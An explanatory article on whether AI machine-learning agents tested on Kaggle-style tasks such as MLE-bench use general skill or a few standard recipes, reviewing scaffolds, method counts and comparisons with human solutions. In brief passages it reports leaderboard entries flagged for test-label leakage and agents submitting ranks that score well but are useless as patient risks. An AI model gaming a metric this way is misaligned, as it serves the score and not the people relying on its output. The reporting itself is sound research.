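# Do machine learning agents trained on competition tasks learn general skill or a few standard recipes?

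## Machine learning agents, competition tasks and standard recipes

A machine learning agent, or ML agent, is a language model that writes, runs and revises machine learning code on its own to meet a stated goal. It receives a dataset and a target, such as predicting house prices with the smallest possible error, and returns its predictions some hours later. The model writes the plans and the code, and a scaffold, which is an ordinary program, prompts the model, runs its code and decides which attempt to develop next.

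Researchers mostly test these agents on old contests from Kaggle, a website where companies and research groups post a dataset and thousands of people compete to predict something from it. Each contest has fixed data, one numerical metric, a time limit and automatic scoring. A task with these features is a competition-style environment. It suits both testing and training agents because a computer can grade every attempt.

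Agents repeatedly use the same few methods on competition tasks. Some researchers take this as a sign that the agents know what works. Others suspect it is a habit that works in competitions but in few other settings.

### One task from start to finish

The Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a Kaggle contest that ended in 2018, gave competitors 159,571 online comments with human labels for six kinds of toxicity, including threats and insults. Competitors had to estimate the probability of each label for another 153,164 comments. The metric is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the six labels. For each label, this area is the chance that a random comment with the label gets a higher score than a random comment without it.

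An agent attempting this task today finds the contest description and the data in a folder. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI benchmark that includes this contest, allows it 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. The agent must train a model and write its predictions to a file. It may not label the comments by hand or look up other people's solutions. A small server checks the file's format but returns no score, so the agent has to estimate its own progress by testing its model on labelled comments held back from training.

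The agent then writes its first drafts, the initial solutions written before any refinement. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), agents write up to five drafts. The paper traces one run on the toxic comments task, where the agent's first idea was to take an existing neural network and continue training all of it on the new data. The code failed, so the agent fixed the bug, looked at the result and then produced improved versions of the same solution. At the end of a run, the scaffold submits the version with the best score on the held-back data, and the benchmark's grading code places it on the contest's original leaderboard. In a contest of this size, bronze requires a place in the top 10% and silver the top 5%. Gold goes to the first ten teams, plus one more for every 500 entrants.

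Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model on this task twenty times. Thirty percent of the runs earned a medal, 5% reached silver and none reached gold. The notes in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository list as a known problem that very little separates the contest's top score from the median. A sensible solution therefore scores close to the winners but often misses a medal for lack of a small improvement.

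### How MLE-bench works

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished Kaggle contests, dropped those organised by ordinary users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so in those cases they made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and checked that example submissions scored about the same on the old and new versions. They rewrote the grading code to run offline and saved a copy of each human leaderboard. They judged 22 contests easy, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. Many later studies use only these 22, known as MLE-bench Lite, because they cost far less to run.

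The main metric is the medal rate, the share of attempts whose score would have won a bronze, silver or gold medal in the original contest. It is a rough measure, partly because bronze requires a top-40% finish in a contest with fewer than 250 teams but a top-10% finish in one with more than a thousand. Audran-Reiss and colleagues add that the gap between the bronze threshold and the best score is often below 3%, so chance in how the data were split can decide whether an attempt wins a medal.

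The choice of contests bears more directly on whether agents learn general skill or standard recipes. Chan and colleagues required a complete problem description, a metric they could compute locally, and training and test data from the same distribution. These requirements are sensible for a benchmark, but they favour problems where the usual procedure of training on one part of the data and checking on another gives a trustworthy answer. Chan and colleagues warn that real AI research often starts without a clear problem statement, and that finding the dataset and the metric is part of the job.

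When the benchmark appeared in October 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of attempts. It paired OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle. With GPT-4o, the medal rate was 8.7% under AIDE, 4.4% under OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, and 0.8% under a third scaffold, MLAB. Agents using OpenHands or MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting for improvements until the 24-hour limit. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well where a well-known approach was enough but struggled to recover from their own mistakes.

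Chan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o was repeating solutions it had seen in pretraining. They rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide which contest each came from, and the medal rate was 8.4%, against 8.5% with the originals. This makes it unlikely that the model was simply recalling solutions to contests it recognised by name. It may still have absorbed general strategies from the many winning write-ups online, which the researchers concede is hard to detect.

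Scores then rose fast. On OpenAI's leaderboard, an entry from May 2025 reached 31.6%, one from December 2025 reached 56.4%, and two from early 2026 reached 61.3%, one of them in half the usual time. Two entries scored higher, at 77.8% and 62.7%, but both are flagged for known leakage of test labels. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaderboard has since paused new submissions to keep results fair and comparable. One problem was that newer agents search the web, consult libraries of past solutions or carry memories from one contest to the next, and outsiders can rarely verify that an agent had no access to the solution for the contest being tested. The rise from 17% to 61% therefore reflects a mix of better models, better scaffolds and outside knowledge. The stronger models released after the pause have no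 entries.

### AIDE and AIRA: searching a tree of programs

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, treats machine learning as a search problem (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). The task is to find, among all possible solution scripts, the one that scores highest on held-back data. AIDE stores every script it has tried in a tree. The root is empty, each other node is a complete Python program with its score, and each branch is a change from one program to the next.

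AIDE picks its next step by a fixed rule. Until the tree holds the set number of first drafts, the model outlines a plan in a few sentences and writes a whole script for it. After that, if a script has crashed and the limit on repairs allows another try, AIDE debugs by showing the model the error message and having it repair the code while keeping the approach. Otherwise AIDE improves the best working script by having the model make exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in score comes from that change. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a version that chooses at random between debugging and improving. Chan and colleagues set the probability so that debugging always came first.

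AIRA, from Meta, keeps the three steps and changes the prompts and the search. Toledo and colleagues guide it by five-fold cross-validation: the script splits the labelled data into five parts, trains five times on four of them, scores each model on the part left out and averages the scores. The greedy version always develops the best script so far, as AIDE does. A second version uses Monte Carlo tree search, which starts at the root and moves at each fork to the branch *v* with the highest value of

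*Q*(*v*) + *c* · √( log *N*(*u*) / (*N*(*v*) + ε) )

Here *Q*(*v*) is the average score of the attempts on that branch, *N*(*v*) is the number of visits to it, *N*(*u*) is the number of visits to its parent, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second term is larger for branches the search has rarely visited, and *c* sets how much this term counts. A third version keeps a population of scripts and sometimes merges two of them.

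The prompts mattered more than the search method. With AIDE's prompts, switching to the more sophisticated search methods made almost no difference. Switching to AIRA's prompts, while keeping the same greedy search and the same model (DeepSeek R1), raised the medal rate on the 22 easier contests from 39.8% to 45.5%.

In these designs, the first drafts largely settle an agent's choice of method, which affects how much anyone can infer from that choice. The debugging prompt in AIRA forbids any change to the core idea, and even its boldest improvement prompt calls for an extension that preserves the solution's core logic. An agent whose drafts all use one type of model will probably spend the rest of the run on that type, whatever other methods its underlying language model could use. For this reason, Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted first drafts in their study, which found that AIDE agents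 favour a couple of model families.

The other is that the prompts steer the model towards particular methods. AIRA's drafting prompt tells the model it is a "Kaggle Grandmaster" and requires five-fold cross-validation, in capital letters. It suggests "battle-tested methods" and perhaps pretrained models for the simple first draft, and data augmentation and ensembles for later ones. Its technical warnings mention LightGBM and timm, a library of pretrained image networks. It also rules out exploratory data analysis, so the model has to choose a method based on a short overview of the data. AIRA does encourage variety by showing the model its earlier drafts and asking for something different each time. Still, when an agent under AIRA submits an ensemble of LightGBM models, the scaffold is partly responsible for that choice.

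Later scaffolds loosen some of these constraints. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed prompts with agents that can inspect the data, run small trials and debug over many turns before submitting a script. Toledo and colleagues had found that choosing the final script by its true test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, and attributed this to overfitting, in which the search exploits quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the data splits, hid the labels from the agent, and concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline in performance. Such noise also hurts unusual ideas, because an agent with an unreliable score cannot tell whether departing from a familiar approach helped.

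### The standard recipes

A standard recipe is a familiar pipeline that a competitor or an agent applies by default to a type of data.

For tables, the standard recipe is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no conditions (is the floor area above 100 square metres?) and assigns a number to each group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence: *F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + η · *h*ₘ(*x*), where the new tree *h*ₘ fits the errors of the previous total *F*ₘ₋₁ and η is a small step size. LightGBM and XGBoost are the common implementations. They train quickly, handle missing values and columns on very different scales, and give good results with little tuning.

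For images, competitors start from a pretrained backbone, a network such as EfficientNet already trained on a large general collection of photographs. They replace its last layer and continue training on the contest's images, which is called fine-tuning. They usually add a fixed set of augmentations (random flips, crops and rotations) that give the network more varied examples without new labels. For text, they fine-tune a network pretrained on large amounts of writing, without the image augmentations.

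Nearly every recipe then adds cross-validation and ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models. If each of *M* models has error variance σ², and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*M*. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, that is 0.64σ², about a third less than a single model's variance, without any new idea about the problem. Averaging ten near-copies of one model gains little, because their errors are highly correlated.

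Human competitors have good reasons to use this recipe. Kaggle ranks them by a single score on data they cannot see, so they use cross-validation to get a private estimate they can trust. When a tiny margin separates bronze from first place, a small, dependable gain from an ensemble is more useful than an original idea that may fail. Pretrained networks reduce the need for labelled data and computing time, which are both scarce. Past winners publish their code, and entrants in the next contest start from it. None of these reasons depends on the recipe being the best way to understand the data, and some of them disappear outside a contest.

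### Two readings of convergence

Convergence here means that agents settle on the same recipes across many tasks and runs. This may reflect competence, since gradient-boosted trees are a strong choice for most tabular datasets, and a skilled engineer with a day to work on one would start there too. It may also reflect a narrow habit, where the agent has learned to use LightGBM on tabular data but cannot tell when another method would be better.

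On an ordinary contest, an agent with general skill and one that has learned only a few recipes would use the same methods and score well, so counting methods cannot tell them apart, even if a few methods dominate. Their behaviour should differ on an atypical task, where the standard recipe for the type of data does badly or does not apply. A competent agent may still start with the recipe, since a quick baseline is useful, but it should notice the poor result and change its approach. An agent that has learned only recipes would probably tune the learning rate, add folds, enlarge the ensemble and submit the recipe anyway.

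Jin and colleagues give an example of an agent adapting a standard recipe. In a later Jigsaw contest, the task is to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, and the test set includes rules that never appear in the 2,029 training rows. Ordinary cross-validation would put comments about the same rule on both sides of each split, which would make the score too high. The agent instead held out one whole rule at a time. The rest of its solution was conventional, with features from a pretrained text network fed into a simple classifier. It changed the part of the recipe that didn't suit the task and kept the rest, as expected under the competence reading. However, the contest description stated that the test would contain new rules, and an agent that had to discover this from the data would be better evidence.

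Even clear evidence that an agent relies on habit would not show where the habit came from. The underlying model may have learned the recipes in general pretraining, from the large amount of Kaggle code on the public web. Its developers may have trained it further on competition tasks, where the recipes earn reward, though they have not published what those tasks were for the 2025 models behind the best-known counts. Or the scaffold may impose the recipe through its prompts and its one-change rule. If the habits come from pretraining, they should be present before any competition training. If they come from competition training, they should grow as that training goes on. If they come from the scaffold, the same model should choose differently under another one.

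## Counting the methods agents choose

Running agents many times and counting the machine learning models they pick can show whether they rely on standard recipes. Audran-Reiss and colleagues did this with six language models on all 75 MLE-bench contests, under both AIDE and AIRA. They ran each combination 10 to 20 times, for a total of 11,000 runs, about 1.2 million scripts and 264,000 GPU hours. The language models were OpenAI's o3, two sizes of its downloadable gpt-oss, and three weaker models (Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM).

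The count covers only first drafts, and each draft has two labels. One is the general type of model the agent planned to train, such as decision trees or a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small learned filters. The other is the specific model, with variants grouped, so EfficientNet-B4 counts as EfficientNet. The labels record plans, so a draft that later crashed counts as much as one that led to a medal. They leave out data preparation, feature engineering and validation, where agents may be more or less inventive than in their choice of model.

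### One language model under two scaffolds

The most quoted figures cover only o3, on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite. Under AIDE, gradient-boosted trees and convolutional networks made up 70% of the first drafts, and LightGBM and EfficientNet made up 43% of the specific models. The greedy version of AIRA spread its drafts more widely. Its four most common types made up 68%: convolutional networks, gradient-boosted trees, transformers (the kind of network behind language models) and hybrids of several approaches. Its nine most common specific models made up 43%, an average of less than 5% each, compared with more than 21% for AIDE's two.

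Both scaffolds ran the same language model on the same contests, and each count rests on at least 1,100 drafts (22 contests, ten runs per contest, five drafts per run). A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, so the scaffold is one cause of the concentration. One likely reason for the gap is that AIRA's prompts ask for something different each time. They also ask for a draft of minimal complexity, then two of moderate complexity, then two advanced ones. An agent that follows these instructions will probably move from something simple to a large network or a hybrid, even if it would otherwise have repeated one method. AIDE's 70% is therefore a default under one set of prompts and is weak evidence about the limits of what o3 knows.

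The comparison can't separate the other two causes, pretraining and any competition training o3 had received, because both scaffolds used the same model. Either could explain the concentration that remained under AIRA.

In some scaffolds, a count of the methods agents choose would mostly reflect the prompt's instructions. *MARS* (2026) prompts the model to propose candidates from different algorithm families, suggests a mix of kernel methods, tree ensembles and deep learning, and adds "do not suggest two different ResNets". By contrast, *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds on four tabular contests, and its instructions for the longest setting focus on XGBoost.

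### Architecture entropy

A figure like 70% depends on how many types one adds together. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore also use Shannon entropy, here called architecture entropy, which takes in the whole distribution:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of drafts that use type *i*, and *H* is in bits. If every draft uses the same type, *H* is zero. If three of five drafts use one type and two use another, *H* = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97. Five drafts of five different types give log₂ 5 = 2.32, the maximum for five drafts.

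For their main comparison they computed one entropy per agent, from its drafts on all 75 contests together. Pooling mixes variety between contests with variety among drafts for the same contest. For example, two invented agents might enter a benchmark that is half tables and half images. One always uses trees for tables and convolutional networks for images. The other picks one of the two methods at random for each draft, whatever the data. Both use trees in half of their drafts, so both have a pooled entropy of 1 bit, even though the first agent never tries an alternative for either type of data.

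Splitting the total separates them. If every task has equal weight and *T* is the number of tasks,

*H*(pooled) = (1/*T*) Σₜ *H*ₜ + *B*

where *H*ₜ is the entropy of the agent's drafts on task *t* alone. The remainder *B* measures how much the mix of types shifts from task to task. The table adds a third invented agent, which uses the usual type for the data nine times in ten and the other type once.

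| Invented agent | Pooled entropy | Within a task | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches the type to the data | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Chooses at random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Matches the type to the data nine times in ten | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

An agent that knows only standard recipes would resemble the top row, but a skilled engineer might too on ordinary contests. The within-task figure therefore helps distinguish them mainly on atypical tasks.

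Audran-Reiss and colleagues report one within-task measure, the average number of different types among an agent's first five drafts on a contest. The mix of tasks can't inflate this number as it does pooled entropy, but the number is a cruder measure. Four drafts of one type and one of another count as two types, and so does a three-two split, although their entropies are 0.72 and 0.97.

They do not report the full split, but their data should be enough to calculate it. Ten to twenty runs of up to five drafts each give up to 50 to 100 drafts per agent on each contest. Calculating entropy for each run and then averaging would give too low a figure, because each run has so few drafts. The coin-tossing agent would score 0.83 bits on average instead of 1, since five tosses cannot split evenly.

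### What the mix of tasks explains

MLE-bench Lite contains many image contests, so a high share of convolutional networks is to be expected. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 200 Kaggle tasks for training and testing agents, lists 21 of the 22 Lite contests. By a rough count, nine of these use images, six text, four tables and two audio.

If an agent used convolutional networks on every image contest, tree-based models on every tabular one, and neither anywhere else, the two types would cover 13 of 21 contests, or 62% of its drafts. Competitors often turn audio into spectrograms, pictures of sound frequencies over time, and classify those with a convolutional network. If the agent did the same, the share would rise to 71%. The missing contest could change either figure by about three points at most.

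So an agent with one conventional default for each kind of data would come close to AIDE's 70%, which makes that figure, the most quoted in the study, weak evidence of narrowness. It isn't evidence against narrowness either, because AIRA used a wider spread of methods on the same contests, which shows that the mix of tasks doesn't force an agent to 70%.

The counts for image classification alone are more informative because the type of data stays fixed. Audran-Reiss and colleagues put eight of the 22 contests in this group. In these contests, AIDE planned to use EfficientNet in almost 40% of its drafts, and three models (EfficientNet, ResNet and LightGBM) covered 75%. AIRA's top three (EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and ViT) covered 38%. AIDE's drafts were therefore concentrated even within one type of data, at least at the level of specific models.

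LightGBM is an unexpected entry on a list of image models. Part of the explanation may be that some image contests also come with a table, such as the numerical measurements of each leaf in the leaf classification contest. But the overall figures suggest that AIDE's agents use LightGBM on a fairly wide range of contests. If EfficientNet took 40% of drafts on eight contests out of 22, it accounts for about 15 of the two models' combined 43 percentage points. Most of the remaining 28 must then belong to LightGBM, although only about a fifth of the contests are tabular. The agents were probably also training LightGBM on features extracted from text, audio or images. That can be a good quick solution, but the counts don't show how often it was.

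### Variety and medals

Across all the runs, agents with higher architecture entropy won medals more often, but the points fall into two clusters that correspond to groups of language models. The stronger cluster contains agents driven by o3 and the two gpt-oss models, and the weaker one contains agents driven by Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. In their first five drafts, the stronger group used 3.5 different architecture types on average and the weaker group used 2.8.

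The two separate clusters of points would produce a positive correlation even if variety and medals were unrelated within each. Audran-Reiss and colleagues give no correlation within either cluster, so it remains open whether variety goes with success among models of similar strength. The correlation was even higher when they replaced medals with the agent's percentile on the human leaderboard or with a normalised score. This helps answer the objection that medals are a noisy measure, but the two clusters remain a problem because they come from the choice of language models.

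Model strength could plausibly produce both variety and medals. A stronger model may follow AIRA's request for varied drafts more faithfully and also write more code that works. In the same study, agents that spent a larger share of their 24 hours on scripts that ran successfully won more medals. All three models in the stronger group also come from OpenAI, so they may share training that favours both variety and medals. A separate experiment in the study reduces variety while keeping the language model fixed, which makes it a better test of whether variety itself helps.

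### Familiar methods and varied code

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report in *MLE-STAR* that language models proposed logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, for the toxic-comment contest, where the standard recipe is to fine-tune a pretrained text network. They suspect that models favour patterns familiar from pretraining and, for tabular data, rely too much on scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library. This motivates their own scaffold, which searches the web for suitable models before it writes any code. They give no count to support the logistic regression example.

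An agent trained by reward on competition tasks should choose a fine-tuned network and an ensemble, because those score better. Logistic regression is more typical of tutorials and quick baselines. If agents do tend to choose it, that fits general pretraining better than competition training, though this single example is weak evidence.

Nam and colleagues also charted the models that agents used for image classification. With Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash as its language model, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a network from 2015. With o3, as described above, AIDE most often used EfficientNet, from 2019. This comparison is less secure than the one between AIDE and AIRA because it spans two studies with separate labelling, but it suggests that the preference for a particular model comes partly from the language model and not only from the scaffold. MLE-STAR, which searches the web, mostly used EfficientNet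 and ViT. The search replaced ResNet with newer models that are just as standard.

Qiang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They ran eight language models on 50 Kaggle tasks under a deliberately minimal scaffold and described the solutions as richly diverse. Their main example is a contest to classify enciphered newsgroup posts by topic. Gemini-2.5-Pro fed counts of short character sequences to a logistic regression on a CPU, while DeepSeek-R1 built a transformer from scratch and trained it on a GPU. For an easy contest to detect cacti in aerial photographs, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote its own small convolutional network.

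These are hand-picked snippets, each from one step of one run. Qiang and colleagues also sorted the solutions into five broad types of model, plus a sixth group for runs with no identifiable model. Different language models often chose different types for the same task. The choice was also strongly associated with the type of data, as trees and linear models dominated on tables and neural networks dominated on images and text.

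That variety is between language models and between tasks. The counts under AIDE cover what one agent does repeatedly on one kind of task, so both findings can be true. The groups are also too broad to detect the concentration that Audran-Reiss and colleagues found, because EfficientNet and a pretrained text network are in the same group.

The enciphered contest, used as an example of diversity, is also a small piece of evidence for the competence reading. The task is atypical because pretraining on normal English helps little with scrambled characters. In the published code, both agents had dropped the standard recipe for text and worked with characters. The evidence comes from two runs that the researchers chose for display.

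### Counts with the models of 2026

Counts made with newer models use different tasks and labels, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful of these counts. It ran four agents, all using the language model Qwen3.8 Flash, on 15 tasks that involve predicting clinical outcomes from structured patient data. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the code of each valid submission and had to cite the lines that supported each label.

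Gradient-boosted trees appeared in 87% of valid runs by AIDE, 89% by OpenAI's Codex, 89% by Autoresearch (Codex instructed to test one change at a time) and 76% by AI Scientist v2. Neural networks appeared in 11% to 38% of runs, and some runs used both. All the data are structured records, so these figures don't reflect a mix of images and tables. The scaffolds differed more in how they combined models. Codex averaged predictions over several random seeds or folds in 89% of runs, while AI Scientist v2 did so in only 31%.

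Seven of the 15 tasks involve predicting how long a patient will survive or stay free of disease, which is less routine because some patients leave a study before the event occurs. Codex used trees in 40 of its 45 runs. Even if it used them in all 24 runs on the other eight tasks, it must have used them in at least 16 of its 21 survival runs. Trees therefore look like a strong default for Codex, and mostly a successful one, since it beat the benchmark's simple baseline on 14 of the 15 tasks.

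A less common choice in the same study looks more like a competition habit. In 14% of valid runs, agents submitted averaged ranks instead of probabilities. The main metric on most of the classification tasks depends only on the ordering of patients, so using ranks doesn't lower the score, but a doctor can't read a rank as a patient's risk. When Zhou and colleagues added the accuracy of the probabilities to the stated goal on one diabetes dataset, no agent used ranks, so the agents' use of ranks followed from the metric, at least on this dataset.

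Neural networks were also rare in an engineering study. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tests agents on judging the health of machines. Of the 58 solutions designed by an agent called Astra, only 6 used a neural network, and most combined several models. The researchers then had Astra simplify its plans by merging each ensemble into a single model, dropping neural networks and keeping each training run under ten minutes. It scored 42.6 with these plans and 44.2 without a plan, so much of the ensembling was apparently unnecessary.

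Two studies from the autumn of 2026 report more variety. In *AgentSSL* (2026), agents write programs that learn from a small labelled dataset and a larger unlabelled one. A language model sorted the programs by strategy, and they covered a broad range, often with several strategies in one program. No method dominates this problem as LightGBM dominates tabular data, which may explain the variety. The count also covers every program the search produced, whereas Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted only first drafts.

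Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, labelled the techniques that agents used on MLE-bench with two strong open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. For each task, they measured how rare each technique was among the other groups of runs. The top two methods for rarity were consistently Malena, their own minimal scaffold, which lets the model work in one long session with few instructions, and MLEvolve, a much more elaborate tree-search system.

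So these models do not need a scaffold to push them towards less common techniques. But rarity here is relative to other agents, so a technique few agents used may still be routine on Kaggle. Malena's runs also drifted towards familiar methods. They began with a balance of data preparation, features and training, then concentrated increasingly on ensembling and model selection as time ran out. Brilliantov and colleagues describe much of the work as one general pipeline followed by something close to a parameter search.

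Agents can also converge on choices that a count of model types would miss. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on further training of a language model, a research task without a Kaggle leaderboard. Within the first hour, all four had picked the same public dataset as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 datasets in the pool, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. One likely reason, which doesn't depend on competition habits, is that agents with the same model, scaffold and context tend to take the same actions, as an Anthropic study of multi-agent systems also describes.

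## Comparing agents' methods with human ones

Architecture entropy can't show whether an agent chooses methods as people would. An agent may repeat one method that people rarely use, or spread its drafts evenly over methods that people often use. Comparing its choices with people's requires human solutions to the same tasks.

Two August 2026 studies comparing agents with people seem to contradict each other. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents mostly reused or recombined human designs. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that one agent's solutions were more novel than those of human medal winners.

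### A method as a list of choices

Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so Yang and colleagues compare choices instead of code. For each task they list the modules that methods for it contain, such as the network, the loss (the error that training reduces) and the way of making final predictions. They also record the options that human methods use for each module. A method then becomes a list with one option per module, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules on which they differ:

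*d*(*m*₁, *m*₂) = Σᵥ [*x*ᵥ(*m*₁) ≠ *x*ᵥ(*m*₂)]

Here *x*ᵥ(*m*) is the option that method *m* uses for module *v*, and the bracket equals 1 if the two options differ and 0 if they match. The distance of an agent's method from human work is its distance from the nearest human method. An invented example for recognising bird species has four modules:

| Method | Network | Input | Loss | Prediction | Distance from the agent's method |
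|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | ViT | Whole photo | Cross-entropy | One model | 2 |
| Human B | ConvNeXt | Photo and close-ups | Cross-entropy | One model | 2 |
| Human C | ConvNeXt | Whole photo | Contrastive | Average of several | 3 |
| Agent | ViT | Photo and close-ups | Cross-entropy | Average of several | – |

The agent's method is two modules away from the nearest human one, although every choice in it has a human precedent. Yang and colleagues call this recombination. Changing the learning rate or rewriting the code doesn't change a method's list of modules, so two methods at a distance of zero have the same design but may have different code.

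Language models drafted the lists of modules from the human papers and code, and experts corrected the lists. The models then placed each agent's method in the design space, and the experts checked a sample. If an agent made a choice that no human method contained but that suited an existing module, the researchers added it as a new option. They counted a method as outside the design space only if the modules could not describe it at all, so a method with a newly invented loss function could still fall inside it.

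### What agents designed for six research tasks

The six tasks come from research papers. They are to recognise bird species, label emotions in short texts, sort papers in a citation network by subject, predict links in a protein network, and solve two forecasting problems. Yang and colleagues collected 327 human entries, between 24 and 81 per task. Six agents worked on every task twice, once with the human papers and code in their folder and once without, making 72 configurations. Three of the agents were Claude Code with different language models, and the others were Codex, Gemini CLI and MLEvolve. Each configuration had 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions, receiving a score after each.

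Of the agents' methods, 45.3% matched a human method exactly, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest one in a single module. The design spaces could describe 96.8% of them, but that is easy to achieve. It is more informative that 95.3% of the individual choices in those methods already appeared in human work. Agents also often reused the same designs. The five most common designs for a task covered 59.7% of the agents' methods on average, and a configuration that could submit ten solutions typically used three or four designs.

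Agents mostly did better when they stayed close to human methods. On five of the six tasks, the best agent method differed from a human one in at most one module, and none of the 23 methods outside the design spaces ranked in the top quarter for its task. The exception was weather forecasting, where the best method differed from the closest human method in three modules.

Ten configurations reached or beat the best human result, eight of them on the emotion task and one each on birds and weather. This count is generous because it compares the best of up to ten scored attempts with the human record. On the other forecasting task, the best agent's error was still 34.7% above the human best. In the strongest methods of the ten successful configurations, 12% of the choices had no human precedent, compared with less than 5% across all methods. The successful methods may therefore have been more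 novel, but eight of the ten configurations were on the emotion task, which alone could explain the difference.

All ten of those strongest methods combined several predictions, and Yang and colleagues say the agents strongly preferred ensembles in general. Picking the best of ten attempts by score would favour ensembles anyway. The tasks come from research, but the researchers set them up as competition-style environments, which don't penalise bulky ensembles. The preference may therefore be a response to the goal of scoring well as much as a habit from Kaggle.

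Supplying the human papers made little difference. Scores improved in 20 of the 36 matched comparisons, fell in 15 and stayed the same in one, and five of the ten successes came with the papers and five without. However, the agents opened only 5.4% of the papers, and they looked at one of the top three methods for the task in only 8 of 36 configurations. Five of the six agents could also search the web, but they looked for existing methods in just 2 of 60 configurations. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effect of supplying papers than about what an agent would gain from reading them.

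Agents that neither read the papers nor searched for them still arrived at human designs nearly half the time, so their language models must have already learned those designs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Training on competition tasks may also have contributed, but pretraining is the more likely source because the matching designs come from published research on subjects such as graphs and forecasting.

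### One language model under two scaffolds, again

The overall figures obscure how much one agent, MLEvolve, differed from the other five. For those five, between 68.1% and 98.8% of each agent's methods were within one module of a human method. For MLEvolve the share was 16.4%, and 57.2% of its methods differed from the nearest human one in three or more modules. Codex and MLEvolve both ran GPT-5.5, so the gap between them comes from the scaffold.

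The scaffold's design may explain this. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a curated list of suitable models for each type of task, drawn partly from competition sites, which should steer it towards familiar choices. But when one branch of the search stalls, the scaffold shows the model the best solutions from other branches, and when the whole search stalls, it combines parts of several solutions. Merging familiar parts would produce methods like the agent's in the table above, which is a new combination of choices that each have a precedent.

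MLEvolve's methods were far from human ones, but this didn't help it on these research tasks. Du and colleagues report that it won medals in 65.3% of attempts on MLE-bench in half the usual time, but here it had the worst average rank of the six agents. Codex used the same language model and ranked only slightly higher, so the model may be as good an explanation for the poor result as the scaffold.

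Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TraceML*, found the same split with a different language model, GPT-5.4-mini. They compared Codex and MLEvolve with 430 version histories of human notebooks from seven Kaggle contests. People switched the network, data representation, objective or validation scheme in 25% of their edits, compared with 9% for Codex and 58% for MLEvolve. Human scores tended to improve in the three versions after such a switch, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. In 9% of the versions where this was possible, the stronger human competitors returned to an approach they had dropped. Codex did that once in 658 versions, and MLEvolve never did. The sample of agents is small (ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve searches), and the people worked over weeks, while the agents had twelve hours. Still, the two scaffolds differed in the same way in both studies, so it is hard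 to attribute an agent's closeness to familiar methods to its language model alone.

Yan and colleagues also found that ensembling made up 19.7% of Codex's editing actions, against 9.8% for the better-placed human competitors. But 78% of Codex's ensemble edits only changed the weights of models it already had, whereas strong competitors more often added a new model. In the human notebooks, a version that added or changed a member was 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve the score, and one that only adjusted the weights was 5.8 points less likely. The formula for averaging suggests this is because the gain comes from differences between the models' errors, which new weights don't create. Codex seems to re-weight out of habit rather than because it can't do otherwise, since a planning prompt cut the re-weighting to about a fifth.

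### Novelty against Kaggle notebooks

Bhushan and colleagues borrow two kinds of novelty from the psychologist Margaret Boden. P-creativity is novelty relative to the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run, and H-creativity is novelty relative to what people have already done, here the public notebooks for the same contest. They tested AIDE with GPT-5, AIDE with the smaller Qwen3-32B, and AIRA with Qwen3-32B on ten Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench, which had between 877 and 3,747 notebooks each. Each run was limited to eight hours and ten working solutions.

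An AI judge, GPT-5, rated novelty within a run and novelty relative to people, each from 0 to 4. For novelty within a run, three trained people also rated 300 attempts on the same scale. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with theirs, compared with 0.64 for the best measure based on text similarity, and the judge did not favour GPT-5's own solutions. For novelty relative to people, a search found the human notebooks most similar to the agent's solution, and the judge compared the solution with them on six dimensions, such as the core algorithm and the data representation. A dimension counted as new only if the agent's solution differed from every notebook found. Bhushan and colleagues report no human ratings for this second use of the judge, although the headline result depends on it.

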